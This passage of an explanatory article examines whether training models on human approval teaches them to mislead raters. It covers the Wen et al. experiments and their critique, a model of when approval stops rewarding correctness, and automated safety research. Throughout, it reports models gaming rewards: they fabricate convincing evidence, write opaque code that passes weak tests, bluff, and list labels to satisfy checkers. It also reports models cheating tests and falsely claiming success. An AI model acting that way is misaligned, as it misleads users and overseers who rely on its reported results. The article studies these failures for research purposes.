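| QuALITY, general | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness hardly improved. The acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain why acceptance rose. Raters did not try less hard either. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

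For QuALITY with the task-specific reward, raters accepted more wrong answers than before and probably also rejected more correct ones. This suggests that the higher miss rate was not only due to raters becoming readier to approve everything. If about half of the answers were wrong, accepting 24 percentage points more of them would by itself raise overall approval by 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. This estimate is rough, and the same calculation is inconclusive for programming.

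The trained QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for both answers at once. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters could not follow, so they had to rely on tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was clearly structured, so the rater could easily find the error.

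In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the earlier increase.

### What the reward models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the QuALITY experiments. Both reward models scored the model's answers using only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. A reward model cannot check whether a quotation is real without the story, so it can do little more than favour arguments that sound right.

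The model in training also received little of each story, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples as insufficient. When they reran the original experiment with the general reward, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

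They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a response that Chandna and colleagues published, that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that real raters cannot check a long text in a few minutes and that popular training software often truncates inputs. The first point is reasonable, but a rater with three minutes and the story can look up at least one quotation, which these reward models could not do. The original paper had also presented its set-up as standard.

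The programming result is stronger evidence because its reward came from running real tests, though too few of them. However, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

None of this evidence shows how often the problem occurs in current models. Chandna and colleagues retested only the general reward on QuALITY and did not rerun the human study. Their result shows that a model can become more accurate when it and its judge have enough information, but not whether people would catch the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Those errors may have been more convincing than the ones that training removed. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that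 this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The percentages in Wen and colleagues' table are therefore a poor guide to today's models, but the incentive remains wherever the judge cannot check the answer.

### When approval stops rewarding correctness

Training on human approval can work even when raters miss most errors. If they approve 90% of correct outputs and 80% of wrong ones, a correct output is still more likely to be rewarded.

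Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common method in which a model writes several answers to one question and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the approval rate for correct answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones, which equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

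In this theory, a small positive J slows training but does not change the final result. But developers have limited time and computing power, so slower training can still produce a worse model. Experiments on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward showed the switch at J = 0 that the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained in these experiments with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 or 14.6, depending on the type of error, compared with 20.8 for a model trained on clean rewards.

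The formula uses one approval rate for all wrong answers, but in the selection example raters approve subtle errors more often than obvious ones. The table continues that example, starting from 60% correct outputs, 30% obvious errors and 10% subtle ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Raters approve 10% of obvious errors and 90% of subtle ones in every round and column. The columns differ only in the percentage of correct outputs that raters approve.

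| Rounds of training | Share correct if raters approve 100% of correct outputs | If they approve 90% | If they approve 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 83% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% | 82% |
| 10 | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

In the last column, raters at first approve 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. J is 0.5, so the formula predicts steady progress. Accuracy rises for two rounds while the obvious errors disappear. But raters approve subtle errors slightly more often than correct outputs, so the subtle errors then spread until they outnumber the correct ones. The overall approval rate keeps rising, from 60% at the start to 81% after two rounds and 86% after twenty.

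Training on approval can therefore keep improving correctness only while raters approve correct outputs more often than the most convincing wrong outputs the model can produce. Their average rate of catching errors is not enough to show whether they do. Training can reach this limit sooner on hard tasks, because raters may reject correct answers they do not understand. The checker whose detection fell to 17% also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

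In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, the damage from a faulty checker depended heavily on the kind of error it made. With a correct checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that got wrong answers accepted only half the time did no such damage, because correct answers still earned more reward.

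A wrong answer can also win because it is easier to produce. Suppose that a model can either make a real attempt at a problem or write a polished bluff. Raters approve 95% of correct answers, 30% of failed attempts and 60% of bluffs. If real attempts succeed with probability c, they win approval with probability

0.95c + 0.30(1 − c) = 0.30 + 0.65c.

This is more than 60% only if c is above about 46%. On harder problems, training favours the bluff, even though raters approve correct answers far more often than bluffs. The model in Wen and colleagues' QuALITY experiments was in a similar position, because most of the shortened stories did not contain the answer. Raters cannot approve correct answers if the model never produces any.

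Developers cannot tell from approvals alone that they have reached the limit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer. The record of answers and verdicts looks the same whether some accepted answers are wrong or all of them are right. Any alarm based on this record will therefore go off equally often in both cases, giving it a d′ of zero. The same reasoning applies to a fixed group of raters who give only verdicts, so someone with better information has to audit a sample of the approved outputs.

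The choice of which errors to fix after an audit also matters. In experiments with automatic checkers, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared pairs of repairs that removed equally many errors, and the resulting models differed in true accuracy by up to 38 points. The study recommends checking whether the wrongly accepted answers are ones the model already gives to many different questions, since training reinforces those most easily.

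### Learning from easier tasks

One way around the limit is to train only on tasks that people can judge reliably and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ranking questions by measures such as school grade. On hard questions, models trained on easy ones often did nearly as well as models trained on hard ones. Training on easy questions can even be the better choice, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

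Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model to score solutions to problems from the three easier levels of a mathematics benchmark. The reward model then helped to select better solutions to problems from the two hardest levels, and to train models on those problems. This may work because recognising a sound step takes similar skills in a short solution and a long one. In Burns and colleagues' study, by contrast, training on easy chess puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

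People still have to label the easy tasks correctly, and someone has to check whether the model does well on the hard ones. The researchers could check this in these experiments because every hard question had a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers have no such answers for tasks that people cannot judge. They give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a good new one. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model may learn to predict their results perfectly without learning anything about honesty.

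Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict success on the hard task without measuring it, or they could find better ways to judge the hard task itself, which brings back the original problem.

Good performance on tasks like ordinary writing is weak evidence that models will generalise to tasks people cannot judge. Good writing has no exact rules, but readers can usually recognise it, so developers can train models directly on their feedback.

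### Help from critics

Helping raters catch more of the convincing errors can also raise the limit. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, model-written criticisms raised detection of planted flaws in summaries from 27% to 45%. A similar improvement would reverse the outcome in the last column of the training table. If raters with a critic caught 30% of subtle errors instead of 10%, and still approved 80% of correct outputs, they would approve correct outputs more often than subtle errors. If the critic also made them reject another 20% of correct outputs, that gain would be lost.

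With a critic in place, training favours errors that neither the critic nor the rater notices. Raters also have to decide which criticisms are right and how much they matter. On an unfamiliar subject, they may defer to the critic instead of to the original model.

Some proposals divide a hard judgement into smaller ones, for instance by having two models debate and asking a person to settle the single point they disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues note that experts may still disagree on some of these smaller questions. The method can help as long as each smaller question is easier than the whole, but it is not yet known whether this is true of research.

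Replacing human judges entirely with models creates other weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe model judges that approved an answer containing only a colon. In one experiment, a model was trained with such a judge, and 94% of its outputs ended up being just the opening "Thought Process:". A panel of model judges helps less than its size suggests because models tend to make the same mistakes. The votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

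### Rewards checked by programs

For mathematics and programming, developers can train models without asking raters to judge each answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests, so fatigue and fluent prose don't affect the result. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematical answers accepted by rule-based checkers were correct. The checkers' main fault was rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

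A program that checks answers tests only what it was written to test. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether an answer produced the correct labels. Trained models learned to list each example's label without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

Tests for code have gaps too. An automated search found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong programs that pass because no test covers the case they get wrong. These programs look like honest attempts, so a human reader would have little reason to suspect them.

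Such gaps do not always ruin training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi list, leaky tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed. The harm depends on whether a model can learn a general way to pass without being right.

People therefore still have to write the tests and answer keys, and check that they measure what the task is meant to achieve. This is a better use of scarce experts than rating outputs one at a time, since one good test can be used to check millions of programs. But a mistake in a test affects every program checked with it, and audits of expert-written benchmarks show how easily reviewers miss such mistakes. Nobody has a program that can check a reply to a worried patient or a judgement about whether an experiment matters.

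### Errors in automated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, apply the argument about approval to AI safety research. Some developers plan to have AI agents do more and more of the work to make their successors safe. People would use the results to estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents never try to sabotage the work.

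The research involves judgements that have no clear standard and people often get wrong, such as how much a small, artificial experiment reveals about a powerful system. If developers train agents on people's approval of such judgements, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch, as in the selection example. Human researchers also write for reviewers, but training optimises agents for approval more strongly.

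Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why review may fail:

- Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents can produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.
- A sound solution may depend on concepts that people cannot follow, in which case they could not recognise a flawed one either.

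Correct studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion when taken together. Suppose ten studies each find a system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads the studies one at a time may never notice the shared assumption.

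In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. But Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer who relies on an overconfident safety estimate may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and the data it cites support only part of the case. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These results fit the idea that models fake success when they cannot achieve it, but they do not show that approval training was the cause or that reviewers would miss the faked results. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

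One proposed way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to have one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. The results would show which kinds of error reviewers miss.
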